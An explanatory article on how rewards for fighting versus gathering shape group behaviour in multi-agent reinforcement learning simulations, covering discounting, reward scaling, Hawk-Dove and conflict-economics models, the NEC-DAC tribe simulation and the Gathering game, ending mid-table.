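# How rewards for fighting and for gathering resources shape group behaviour in multi-agent simulations

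## Rewards, weights and learning agents

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which many decision-makers, called agents, act in a shared world. Researchers use these simulations to study how groups come to compete, divide up work or avoid each other. In many of them, the agents learn. Each agent starts out acting more or less at random and changes its behaviour in ways that earn it more points. Points usually come from fighting members of a rival group and from tasks such as gathering food, mining or building. The person who writes the simulation decides how much each is worth, say 10 points for defeating a rival and 1 for picking an apple. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), an overview of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), points out that changing only the rewards can produce anything from full cooperation to intense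 competition.

### One learner, then several

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), describes it as a loop. At each time step the agent observes the state of its world, picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state and the loop repeats. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, and in most recent work this is a neural network. The agent has to try different actions because the reward only scores what happened, without indicating which action would have been right.

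What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most simulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. With γ = 0.95, it counts for about 0.006. Albrecht and colleagues stress that the discount factor is part of the objective rather than a setting of the algorithm, so changing it gives the agent a different problem. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Many algorithms learn by estimating the return that follows each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state.

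This is harder when several agents learn at once, because each one's reward depends on what all the others do. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose agent A always plays rock, and agent B learns to answer with paper. A then loses every round and switches to scissors, which makes B's policy the worst one available, although the rules of the game haven't changed. This is called non-stationarity. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents a much-used pair of simulations in which each agent treats the other as part of a changing environment, as most of the simpler multi-agent methods do.

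A higher reward for kills makes fighting more attractive to an agent, but it also makes the agent's rivals more dangerous, so the total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct one. The same rewards can also lead to more than one stable outcome. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes. But early in training, when the other hunter still acts at random, hunting stag yields an average of 2 points and hunting hare 2.5, so learners tend to settle on hunting hare, the lower-scoring outcome, and stay there.

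### Reward per event and reward per step

An event reward is the number of points an agent receives when a given event happens. Leaving discounting aside, an agent's total for an episode is a weighted sum of event counts:

R = w(win) × N(win) + w(death) × N(death) + w(task) × N(task)

The designer sets the weights w, usually with a negative one for dying, and the learned behaviour determines the counts N. This general form also appears in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where the reward at each step is a weighted sum of several components, with weights that add up to 1. The combat-to-task ratio is the reward for winning a fight divided by the reward for one unit of the task, which is 10 in the example of kills and apples.

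It is tempting to read that ratio as a measure of how strongly the simulation favours fighting. It is a poor one, since events take different amounts of time. Take an episode of 600 steps, and suppose that finding and beating a rival takes 50 steps on average and finding an apple takes 4:

- Fighting: 10 points every 50 steps, or 0.20 points per step.
- Gathering: 1 point every 4 steps, or 0.25 points per step.
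- Over the episode: 120 points from fighting, 150 from gathering.

The agent does better to pick apples even though the reward for a win is ten times the reward for an apple. Fighting becomes the better choice only when that ratio exceeds 50/4 = 12.5, and near that point a small change in either reward can switch the agent from one activity to the other. The break-even ratio falls when apples are scarcer. If each apple takes 6 steps to find, gathering yields 0.17 points per step and fighting is better at the original rewards. Discounting raises the break-even ratio because the first apple arrives long before the first win. In this example, it rises to about 16 with γ = 0.99 and about 53 with γ = 0.95.

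This reasoning is older than its use in simulations. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) starts from the observation that collecting the most reward in a fixed time means achieving the highest reward rate, so an animal weighing an option must account for the reward it could have collected elsewhere in the meantime. Ecologists apply a similar rule to foraging, the marginal value theorem, under which an animal should leave a patch of food when the patch's yield falls below the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

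Trained agents come fairly close to the rule. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained twelve agents in a flat world with two patches. A patch gave less reward the longer an agent stayed in it, and recovered once the agent entered the other one. The theorem predicts longer stays when travel is longer, and the agents stayed about 9.6 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches. They also stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than was optimal. Discounting should cause overstaying because it lowers the value of the richer but more distant patch, and agents with a discount factor nearer to 1 did overstay less. The algorithm also made a difference in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) used an apple-gathering game in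 which the quantity to maximise is the reward from n steps in a patch divided by n plus the travel time. An agent that learned to predict its surroundings came closer to the optimum than agents that learned from reward alone. Neither experiment included rivals, so the results support the rule for a single forager but don't show how well it holds when other agents are learning too.

### Ratios and scale

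Multiply every event reward by the same positive number c, and every return grows by exactly that factor:

cr₀ + γcr₁ + γ²cr₂ + … = cG

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) and *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) both give short proofs along these lines. Rewards of 10 for a win and 1 for an apple therefore set the same problem as rewards of 1,000 and 100, and a designer who rewards four kinds of event has only three independent ratios to choose.

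A constant bonus on every step, which both works also call harmless, is harmless only if the agent has no influence on how long the episode lasts. Albrecht and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, while the second gives −0.1 and has a 1 in 100 chance of ending it. Repeating the second action yields about −10 in total, so the agent should choose the first. If 0.5 is added to every reward, the first action yields −0.5 and repeating the second yields about +40. In a simulation where agents can die, a flat bonus per step rewards staying alive, so agents risk losing more reward in every fight.

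The result about multiplication applies to the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. Neural networks learn by small corrections whose size depends on the numbers they receive, so very large or very small rewards can disrupt learning. In a test reported in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied all rewards by 1,000. A common algorithm called A2C then scored 0.002 on a scale from 0 (random play) to 1 (perfect play), but it scored 0.996 with a component that automatically rescales its learning targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) also found that rescaling rewards had large effects, with no consistent pattern across tasks.

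Cooperation can be fragile in the same way. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. In one existing method, agents learn to pay each other for good behaviour. These agents kept cooperating at the original payoffs but stopped when the experimenters multiplied all payoffs by the same factor. This change left the dilemma the same, but the payments the agents had learned to make were still sized for the original payoffs.

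A researcher who raises the reward for a kill from 1 to 1,000 and leaves the reward for an apple at 1 changes both the ratio between the two rewards and the size of the numbers that reach the network. Either change could cause a shift in behaviour. Rescaling the rewards to a common range removes much of this ambiguity, provided it does not also add a constant to them.

### Why designers set the weights by hand

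Researchers who study conflict need agents to both fight and gather, and lopsided weights easily eliminate one of these behaviours. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) gives an example from outside combat. Its agent was penalised for elapsed time and for accelerating backwards or forwards. When the time penalty had no weight, the agent could learn to do nothing, because standing still incurred neither acceleration penalty. Other designers choose rewards to speed up learning. In chess, the only natural reward comes at the end, which gives a beginner little information about which moves earned it, so designers of similar games add small rewards for useful events along the way (reward shaping). Still others adjust the weights to raise the win rate. Weights chosen that way reflect what helped one algorithm in one game, so they are weak evidence of what a kill is worth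 relative to a resource anywhere else.

### What a designer can change

The most visible setting to adjust is the number of points an agent gets or loses for an event, such as a kill, a death or a collected resource. A designer can also leave the points alone and change whose outcomes count in an agent's reward. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), an agent's "credo" is a set of weights on its own reward, its team's reward and the reward of the whole system. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise weighs an agent's own reward against that of others, an idea from social psychology. A foraging example from Maisonhaute and colleagues shows that these weights can change behaviour even when there is no fighting. Two agents collect resources, with a small penalty for each step. If they share all reward, they do best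 to split the field and finish quickly. If each keeps its own reward, an agent can earn more by going first for the resources nearest the other agent, even though the job then takes longer.

A group can do better when its agents keep some weight on their own rewards. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, six agents that put all their weight on the system's reward settled into three pickers and three cleaners, according to *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023). Agents that put 20% of the weight on their own reward found a better division of labour, probably because a reward shared by everybody carries little information about what any one agent contributed.

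Preferences about sharing can also reintroduce the scale problem. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives each agent a target split of reward between itself and its group, and computes an extra reward from the gap between the target and the actual split. Because the split is a proportion, doubling all the game's points doesn't change it. The weight on the extra reward doesn't change either, so the preference has less influence relative to the points.

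Finally, a designer can change features of the world, such as how scarce resources are, how far apart they lie, and how long a defeated agent stays out of play. In the apple-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, hitting a rival earns no points, yet agents learned to attack more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. In the example of kills and apples, an agent that sits out 40 steps after a defeat loses the 10 points it would have gathered, even if the designer set the penalty for dying at zero. The winner may gain points because it has the apples to itself for those 40 steps. A combat-to-task ratio leaves out such indirect benefits of combat.

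### Competition between groups and cooperation within them

Albrecht and colleagues sort reward schemes by how the agents' interests relate. In a common-reward scheme, all agents receive the same reward, so their interests coincide. In a zero-sum scheme, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Schemes in between are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Simulations with groups usually combine these schemes, since teammates may share every point while opposing teams compete for the same points.

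Competition between groups and cooperation within a group are therefore separate quantities that need separate measurements. Competition could be measured by attacks on outsiders per episode, and cooperation by joint attacks, rescues or resources given to teammates. The definitions don't require one to fall when the other rises. Suppose a kill takes two attackers, their team earns 10 points and the victim's team loses 10. If only the agent that lands the last blow gets the points, agents have little reason to help each other. If teammates share the points, helping is rewarded, so agents may learn to hunt in pairs, which increases both cooperation within the team and violence between teams. If all the weight goes to the system's total instead, the +10 and −10 cancel, which removes the reward for attacking. Both quantities can also be low, as in a population of solitary gatherers that ignore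 teammates and rivals. If an experimenter raises the reward for kills and reports only that attacks increased, readers cannot tell whether cooperation within teams rose, fell or stayed the same.

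## Simple models of the choice between fighting and gathering

A few models of fighting and gathering are small enough to solve exactly. They show how much fighting to expect at a given reward. That amount depends heavily on whether the reward for fighting comes from the designer, from a prize that two agents both want, or from goods that a rival has produced.

### One agent dividing its time

Suppose an agent spends a share x of its time fighting and the rest gathering. Fighting yields a constant f points per step and gathering a constant g. The agent's income per step is

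xf + (1 − x)g = g + x(f − g)

This is a straight line in x, so the best choice is at one end. The agent should always fight if f is larger than g, and never if f is smaller. In the earlier example of kills and apples, the break-even reward for a kill is 12.5 points. Raising the reward from 10 to 12 therefore doesn't change the best split, but raising it from 12 to 13 moves all of the agent's time from gathering to fighting.

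Few simulated agents face such a clean choice, since an agent on its way to a rival can pick up the apples it passes. But a more general result holds whenever the reward is a weighted sum. Each policy fixes the expected event counts, so its return is a linear function of the weights, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). The best achievable return is therefore the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one per policy. This edge is piecewise linear (made of straight segments) and convex (here, its slope never decreases). *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states both properties as theorems for the best return from any starting state.

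Here are three invented policies for a 600-step episode in which an apple earns 1 point and a kill earns w points:

| Policy | Kills | Apples | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherer | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Patroller | 8 | 70 | 8w + 70 |
| Hunter | 12 | 0 | 12w |

The gatherer's policy is best when w is below 10, the patroller's when w is between 10 and 17.5, and the hunter's when w is above 17.5. As w rises, the number of kills under the best policy jumps from 0 to 8 and then to 12. An agent that always found the best policy would behave the same at w = 11 as at w = 17, but very differently at w = 9. The jumps would be obvious in a plot of kills but hard to spot in a plot of total reward, because two policies earn the same reward at the point where one overtakes the other.

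Some policies are not best at any weight. If the patroller found 45 apples instead of 70, either the gatherer or the hunter would beat it at every value of w. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example from mining. One site holds one mineral, a second site holds another, and a third holds smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site even though no pair of prices makes it the most profitable. Similarly, a designer who wants agents that both fight and gather may find that no choice of weights makes such a policy the best. The designer then has to change the simulated world or stop using a weighted sum.

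Because the upper edge is convex, its slope never falls as w rises. This slope is the number of kills under the best policy (the discounted number, if rewards are discounted). So for a single agent in a fixed world, a higher reward for kills can't lower that number. This isn't guaranteed once other agents respond to the change.

### Crowding

In a group, the income from gathering usually depends on how many others are gathering. Suppose it is 10(1 − 0.8s) points when a share s of the agents gather, and that fighting pays a constant F. Agents switch to whichever activity pays more until both pay the same:

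10(1 − 0.8s) = F, so s = (10 − F)/8

With F = 4, three quarters of the agents gather, and with F = 8, one quarter do. No agents fight when F is below 2, because gathering yields 2 even if they all do it, and none gather when F is above 10. Between those limits, each extra point for fighting moves 12.5% of the population from gathering to fighting. Because of crowding, the population therefore shifts gradually, whereas the single agent switched suddenly. The balance is also stable. If only half the agents gathered at F = 4, gathering would yield 6, and some of the fighters would go back to it.

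At the balance every agent earns F, which is less than the group could average. With F = 4, 25% of agents fight when each keeps its own reward, and the average is 4 points. If 62.5% fought instead, each gatherer would earn 7 points and the average over all agents would be 5.1. Agents that shared all their reward would do best with this second split. Sharing leads to more fighting in this model because each agent that switches from gathering to fighting leaves more food for the others, and its fighting doesn't reduce anyone's reward.

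A constant F above zero is a strong assumption, because the points have to come from outside the fight. In a zero-sum fight, where a win gives +1 and a loss −1, the average direct reward across all fighters is zero however skilled they are. An agent that wins 80% of its fights earns 0.6 points per fight on average, but its opponents lose 0.6. With F = 0 in the example above, everybody gathers. If agents can refuse to fight, the weaker fighters do better by leaving. This makes the average remaining opponent stronger, until the rest do better by leaving too.

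There are two possible exceptions to this. An attacker may be able to force a gatherer to fight, in which case agents that never chose to fight bear part of the loss. Winning may also have indirect benefits, such as fewer competitors for the remaining apples.

### Hawks and doves

A constant F also ignores that fighting gets more dangerous as more agents do it. Biologists studied this problem in animals. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price asked why animals with dangerous weapons seldom use them on their own species. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that no rare alternative can outdo once most of the population follows it. The simplest such game is Hawk-Dove, and its standard solution comes from Maynard Smith and Parker in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976).

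Two animals meet over a prize of value V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs it C. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, as do two doves, so the average payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. The population is in balance when the two are equal:

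p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

Moving the terms around gives (1 − p)V = p(C − V), and so p = V/C. This holds when V is smaller than C. If V is larger, a hawk does better than a dove against any opponent, and everybody fights. Doubling the prize twice with an injury cost of 10 gives:

| Prize V | Share of hawks | Contests in which both fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
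| 8 | 80% | 64% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |

The first doubling of the prize doubles the share of hawks and quadruples the share of contests in which both sides fight. The average payoff falls by a third despite the larger prize, because the added losses from injury exceed the gain. The second doubling raises the share of hawks by only a quarter, and a third doubling would not change behaviour. An experimenter who doubles the prize may therefore find a large effect or none, depending on the starting value. Doubling V and C together never changes the share of hawks.

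Groups with the same share of fighting can differ in who fights. Maynard Smith (1974) explains in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that a mixed strategy can mean that individuals specialise or that every individual varies its behaviour at random. A group in which 40% of agents always fight has the same total number of attacks as one in which every agent fights 40% of the time. He also cautions that V, the value of a contested food item, is what the loser must spend to find another like it, rather than the energy in the food. In a simulation, making apples scarcer can therefore raise V even if the points for an apple stay the same.

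Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper used a computer simulation with five strategies and 2,000 contests for each pairing, and did not contain the V/C formula. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and every dangerous attack had a 10% chance of causing such an injury. Two hawks averaged −19.5 points each, close to the −20 that (V − C)/2 would give. But the V/C formula's prediction of 60% hawks is far too high here, because the animals had more options. One of the five strategies, Retaliator, fought harmlessly unless the opponent made a dangerous attack. Retaliators averaged 29 points against each other, while a hawk fighting them averaged −18.1, so natural selection would leave very few hawks.

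Maynard Smith and Price then considered what would reverse the result. Moderate changes to the numbers would not, but Hawk would become the best strategy if a contestant lost 100 points for retreating unhurt, the same as for a serious injury, even if the reward for winning stayed the same. Raising the chance of injury per attack from 10% to 90% would also make Hawk stable, because the first to strike would usually win. A designer who looks only at the reward for a kill would miss both effects.

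### Fighting over what others produce

In the conflict models that the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas helped to develop, agents have to produce the prize they fight over, whereas in Hawk-Dove it already exists. Agents in these models gain from fighting only through what they capture. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) studies this trade-off between production and coercion, and *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) gives a simple version with two equal rivals.

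Each rival has E units of effort. It puts G of them into fighting and the rest into production, where each unit yields one unit of goods. Everything the two produce goes to the winner of a contest between them. Rival 1 wins with probability

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The number m measures the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly extra effort affects the outcome. A rival that puts in twice the other's effort wins 59% of the time when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 89% when m is 3. Economists typically assume that m is at most 1, as Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (2025), because this ensures a solution in which neither side randomises.

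Rival 1 expects to earn p₁(2E − G₁ − G₂). Moving one more unit of effort into fighting raises p₁, but it also removes one unit from the total, of which rival 1 would have received p₁ on average. At the best choice the gain and the loss are equal. When both rivals put in G, each wins half the time, a small extra effort raises the probability of winning by m/(4G) per unit, and the total is 2(E − G). So

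m/(4G) × 2(E − G) = 1/2

which simplifies to m(E − G) = G, and therefore

G = mE/(1 + m)

With E = 100 and m = 0.5, each rival puts 33 units into fighting and expects to earn 67. If m rises to 1, each puts in 50 and expects to earn 50. Both would earn 100 if neither fought, but this is unstable because a rival that put one unit into fighting would win all 199 units of goods.

Doubling the points for every unit of goods would draw the agent towards gathering in the single-agent model. In the present model it has no effect on behaviour, because it doubles the value of both the goods a fighter can capture and the goods a fighter fails to produce. The combat-to-task ratio is zero throughout, yet half of all effort goes into fighting when m = 1.

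A direct reward for winning increases fighting effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also solve the case of a fixed prize, in which fighting effort is proportional to the prize. With m = 1, each rival spends 25 on fighting when the prize is 100 and 50 when it is 200. Adding a bonus B for the winner to the production model combines the two cases and gives G = m(E + B/2)/(1 + m). With E = 100 and m = 1, a bonus of 40 raises each rival's fighting effort from 50 to 60.

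If the loser also loses 40 points, fighting effort rises further, to 70. The combat rewards then cancel out, as in the zero-sum example with +1 and −1, but they still increase fighting because each rival responds to the gap between winning and losing. Each rival's expected income falls from 50 to 30. Unlike in the crowding example, neither rival can avoid the contest by gathering.

A poorer rival may put a larger share of its effort into fighting than a richer one. If one rival has 140 units of effort, the other has 60, and m = 1, the model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas has both put 50 units into fighting. That is 36% of the richer rival's effort and 83% of the poorer one's, and both expect to earn 50. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, explains that poorer contenders have more reason to fight, and that the richer side pulls ahead only if the contest is decisive enough. Skill at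 production can have a similar effect. If the rivals have equal effort but one is four times as productive, the productive one loses more from each unit it diverts to fighting. With m = 1, it fights half as hard as the other and wins only a third of the time. In a simulation, a group that is good at gathering may therefore lose most of its fights with a less skilled group, even if both have identical rewards.

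The outcome also depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. In the formula above, a side that puts nothing into fighting loses everything to an opponent that puts in any effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a rule under which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. Peace can be stable under the difference rule. In one example, neither of two rivals fights over a prize of 100, and each expects to get 50. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side puts about 66 into fighting and takes 93% of the prize, while the second puts in nothing and gets the remaining 7%.

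### Learning, delay, space and coordination

All of these solutions describe a point at which no agent gains by changing its behaviour, but learning agents may not reach it. Maynard Smith mentions a game with three strategies in which a simulated population cycled without settling. Even a lone agent can have trouble learning the better choice near a threshold. With a kill reward of 13, hunting earns 156 points per episode and gathering earns 150, a difference that could easily disappear in the noise of training. The threshold also changes as the agent learns, because a beginner needs more than 50 steps to find and beat a rival.

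Agents discount delayed costs as well as delayed rewards. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of V = 4 and an injury cost of C = 10, the predicted share of hawks is 40%. If the injury cost arrives 20 steps after the fight, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per step values it at only 3.6. This is less than the prize, so the predicted share of hawks rises to 100%.

Space affects which agents meet, whether a weaker agent can escape, and how decisive fighting is. Designers rarely set decisiveness directly, because it follows from things like weapon range and map layout. Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio rule suits an open battlefield with full information, while the difference rule suits a world with refuges and imperfect information. If he is right, adding hiding places to a map could make peace stable without any change to the rewards.

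The contest models treat each side as a single decision-maker, but a group of learning agents has to coordinate, and this difference can change the conclusion. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) finds that a mix of fighting and production can last only if incomes stay above the minimum for survival and decisiveness stays below a threshold greater than 1, beyond which the mix breaks down abruptly. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) adds the collective action problem, in which each member of a group would rather leave the fighting to others, and finds that the mix then survives even at high decisiveness.

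The V/C formula assumes that the two animals cannot tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith and Parker show that rivals can coordinate if one of them arrived first and both know it. The rule "fight if you were first, retreat if you were second" is then stable, even when arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. With V = 4 and C = 10, animals that follow it earn an average of 2 points per contest instead of 1.2, and none get hurt. The opposite rule, under which the latecomer wins, is equally stable, so the payoffs alone don't determine which rule a population will adopt.

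## Tribes that build towers and fight: the NEC-DAC simulation

In the models above, each side knows its payoffs and distance plays no part. Agents in the NEC-DAC (Neurally Encoded Culture – Distributed Autonomous Communicators) simulation have to learn which actions are rewarded, and they walk a long way to earn most of their rewards. Williams (2025) used the simulation in *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, his 2006 UCLA doctoral dissertation, posted online in June 2025, to study how tribes of agents learn to coordinate through signals. Each agent makes decisions with its own neural network, and a tribe's "culture" is the shared system of behaviour that its members develop by learning and signalling. He mainly asked how signals and authority hierarchies affect a tribe's performance and how culture passes from one generation to the next, in a setting that included combat.

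### The world and its rewards

A typical run has two tribes of ten agents in a world 2,048 units wide. The task is to build a tower by stacking numbered bricks in the right sequence. Agents can also fight members of the other tribe. The outcome of a fight depends on each agent's combat power, whether it is carrying a brick, and whether it is defending near the tower.

An agent gets 10 points for a brick, 1 point for winning a fight and −1 for losing one. The combat-to-task ratio is therefore 0.1, and the combat rewards are zero-sum.

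Williams chose these numbers because they produced a mix of building and fighting that he judged balanced, so the presence of both activities is a condition he imposed rather than a finding. He describes the effect of the ratio only in words, and the dissertation has no table comparing behaviour at different ratios, so it is unclear whether fighting would increase gradually or suddenly if a win earned 2 points, or 5.

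### What a distant brick is worth

With bricks worth ten times as much as wins, it may seem odd that the agents fight at all. Part of the answer could be the discount factor. When an agent receives a reward, the learning rule also credits the decisions that led up to it. In the dissertation's formula, this credit shrinks by a factor of 0.75 for each decision cycle, and a cycle lasts 2.1 seconds. A brick that is k cycles away is then worth

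10 × 0.75ᵏ

points now. For k = 8 this comes to 1.0, the same as an immediate win. An agent walks about 48 units per cycle, so eight cycles of walking cover about 384 units, less than a fifth of the world's width. If the brick is any further away, a certain win now is worth more.

A different discount factor would change this a great deal, even with the same rewards:

| Discount factor | Cycles until a brick is worth 1 point | Walking distance in that time |
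|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8 | 384 units |
| 0.90 | 22 | about 1,050 units |
| 0.95 | 45 | about 2,150 units |
| 0.99 | 229 | about 11,000 units |

At 0.99, an agent would prefer a brick anywhere in the world to a win, while at 0.75 it would prefer only a nearby brick. Delay comes from walking to the bricks, finding them, and waiting for each one's turn in the tower's sequence.

The agent could often win a fight and still get the brick, although the comparison so far assumes it must choose between them. Suppose a fight takes one cycle and the brick is still there afterwards. If the brick is four cycles away, going straight for it is worth 3.2 points, while fighting first is worth 1 + 2.4 = 3.4. At three cycles, going straight for the brick is slightly better (4.22 against 4.16). So an agent that was sure of winning would stop to fight on its way to any brick more than about 150 units away.

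Few agents can be sure of winning, though. An agent that wins 75% of its fights earns an average of 0.5 points per fight, which is less than a brick is worth if it lies within about 500 units. For an agent that wins 60%, that distance is about 650 units. An agent with even odds earns nothing on average from fighting and should prefer a brick at any distance. The same three rewards could therefore lead strong fighters to fight and weak ones to build.

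These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured from the agents' behaviour. They leave out the learning rule's "forgiveness factor", so the true break-even distance may be different. More seriously, the code in the dissertation's appendix doesn't match the formula. The code applies the discount once per completed decision instead of once per 2.1-second cycle, so a long walk that follows from a single decision is discounted only once. Credit goes back only three decisions, and any decision that receives credit for a brick gets at least 4 points, far more than for a win.

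If the reported runs used this code, distance mattered only by affecting how many decisions an agent needed to fetch a brick. An agent that needed two or three would have good reason to ignore a fight, while one that kept changing course would never learn that its first steps had helped. Both the code and the formula make long tasks harder to learn than short ones, but only the formula supports a break-even distance of 384 units.

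### When winning earned no points

Williams also tried a variant with no direct reward for winning. The loser dropped its brick and was stunned for 5, 20 or 50 seconds, so a win could still bring indirect benefits, but fighting became rare. He then added the direct reward to bring fighting back and encourage some agents to specialise in it.

The stuns were long enough to matter. At normal walking speed, an agent covers about 110 units in 5 seconds, 460 in 20 seconds and 1,140 in 50 seconds, so the longest stun kept a loser still for long enough to have crossed more than half the world. Even so, the stuns did not make fighting worthwhile.

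One likely reason is that the winner received little of the benefit. Stunning a rival leaves more bricks for everybody in the winner's tribe, including those who stayed out of the fight. This is the collective action problem that Hausken added to the models of conflict. The benefit also comes late, since the winner must then find a brick and bring it back, and the learning rule gives little or no credit to decisions made long before a reward. The winner gains sooner only when the victim was carrying a brick and drops it.

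The loser, by contrast, suffers the full effect of the stun. Under the formula, a 5-second delay halves the value of whatever it was about to earn, and a 20-second delay reduces that value to about 6%. An agent unsure of winning would risk a lot for a small, distant gain if it fought.

This explanation is a conjecture, and it depends on the details of this world. In the apple-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, agents did learn to attack without earning points for it. But the variant shows that the fighting in the main version of NEC-DAC depended heavily on the added point. Williams left more natural rewards for combat to future work.

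### Who fights and who builds

Being barred from carrying bricks also led agents to fight more in trials that divided them into "spotters" and "fetchers". Such a ban doesn't change the points for a win, but it removes the main alternative to fighting, so a ratio of 0.1 matters little for an agent that can't earn the 10 points.

Agents also took on different roles without being told to. In one example, five agents specialised in particular bricks while a sixth explored and defended. Williams found that roles within a tribe differed roughly three to four times as much when a rival tribe was present as when the tribe was alone.

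The simulation does not firmly establish that conflict with outsiders produces a division of labour, partly because random behaviour scored higher than learned behaviour on the measure used. A high score can therefore mean either that agents have settled into useful roles or that their behaviour is erratic. The example of the six agents suggests useful roles, but it is a single case.

The second problem is that a rival tribe not only adds combat but also makes bricks scarcer by taking them, and doubles the number of agents in the world. Scarcity alone could make agents specialise. If several agents go after the same brick, most waste the trip, so each has a reason to look for one the others ignore.

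*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes this process in a setting without combat. Identical agents compete for rewards in several kinds of rounds. Two specialists in the same kind of round each get half the reward on average, while a lone specialist in another kind gets all of it. The weaker of the two therefore tends to move to the less crowded niche. Agents specialised even when the experimenters removed a bonus for occupying a niche. The agents were individuals, not tribes, so the result doesn't establish what happened in NEC-DAC, but it makes scarcity a serious alternative explanation.

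Two further comparisons could separate the explanations. In the first, the rival tribe could take bricks but not fight. If differentiation stayed as high as before, combat would not be needed to explain it. In the second, rivals could fight but would have their own supply of bricks, so they would add combat without making bricks scarcer. Both comparisons would also need a measure on which random behaviour scores low.

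## Fighting without a reward for fighting: the Gathering and Wolfpack games

In NEC-DAC, fighting became rare when winning earned no points. But in Gathering, an apple-collecting game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, agents learned to shoot at each other even though hits earned them nothing. The same paper includes a hunting game, Wolfpack, in which the experimenters directly varied the reward for cooperating.

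### Gathering

Two players move around a grid that contains a patch of apples. Picking an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps, the respawn time. A player can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and a player that takes two hits drops out of the game for a set number of steps, the removal time. A hit changes neither player's points, so the combat-to-task ratio is zero, and the only benefit of shooting is having the apples to oneself while the other player is out.

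Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action. Agents saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and had eight actions to choose from: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the discount factor was normally 0.99. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times agents fired divided by the time that both players were in the game. Without this division, long removal times would lower the count because there was often nobody to shoot at.

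They then varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit removed a rival, with 40 million steps of training. Agents fired the beam more when either time was longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

The paper calls the removal time the "conflict cost". In Hawk-Dove, a higher cost of injury leads to fewer hawks, but in Gathering a higher conflict cost led to more shooting. The difference is that in Gathering, the shooter can gather alone while its victim is out of the game.

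A rough calculation shows how the two settings interact. Suppose apples grow in 10 places, an agent can pick at most one apple every four steps, and shooting a rival takes 10 steps in which the attacker picks nothing. The patch then supplies at most 10 apples per respawn time:

| Respawn time | Apples per step when sharing | Apples per step when alone | Removal time needed to repay the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
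| 20 steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | Never repaid |
| 30 steps | 0.17 | 0.25 | 20 steps |
| 40 steps | 0.125 | 0.25 | 10 steps |
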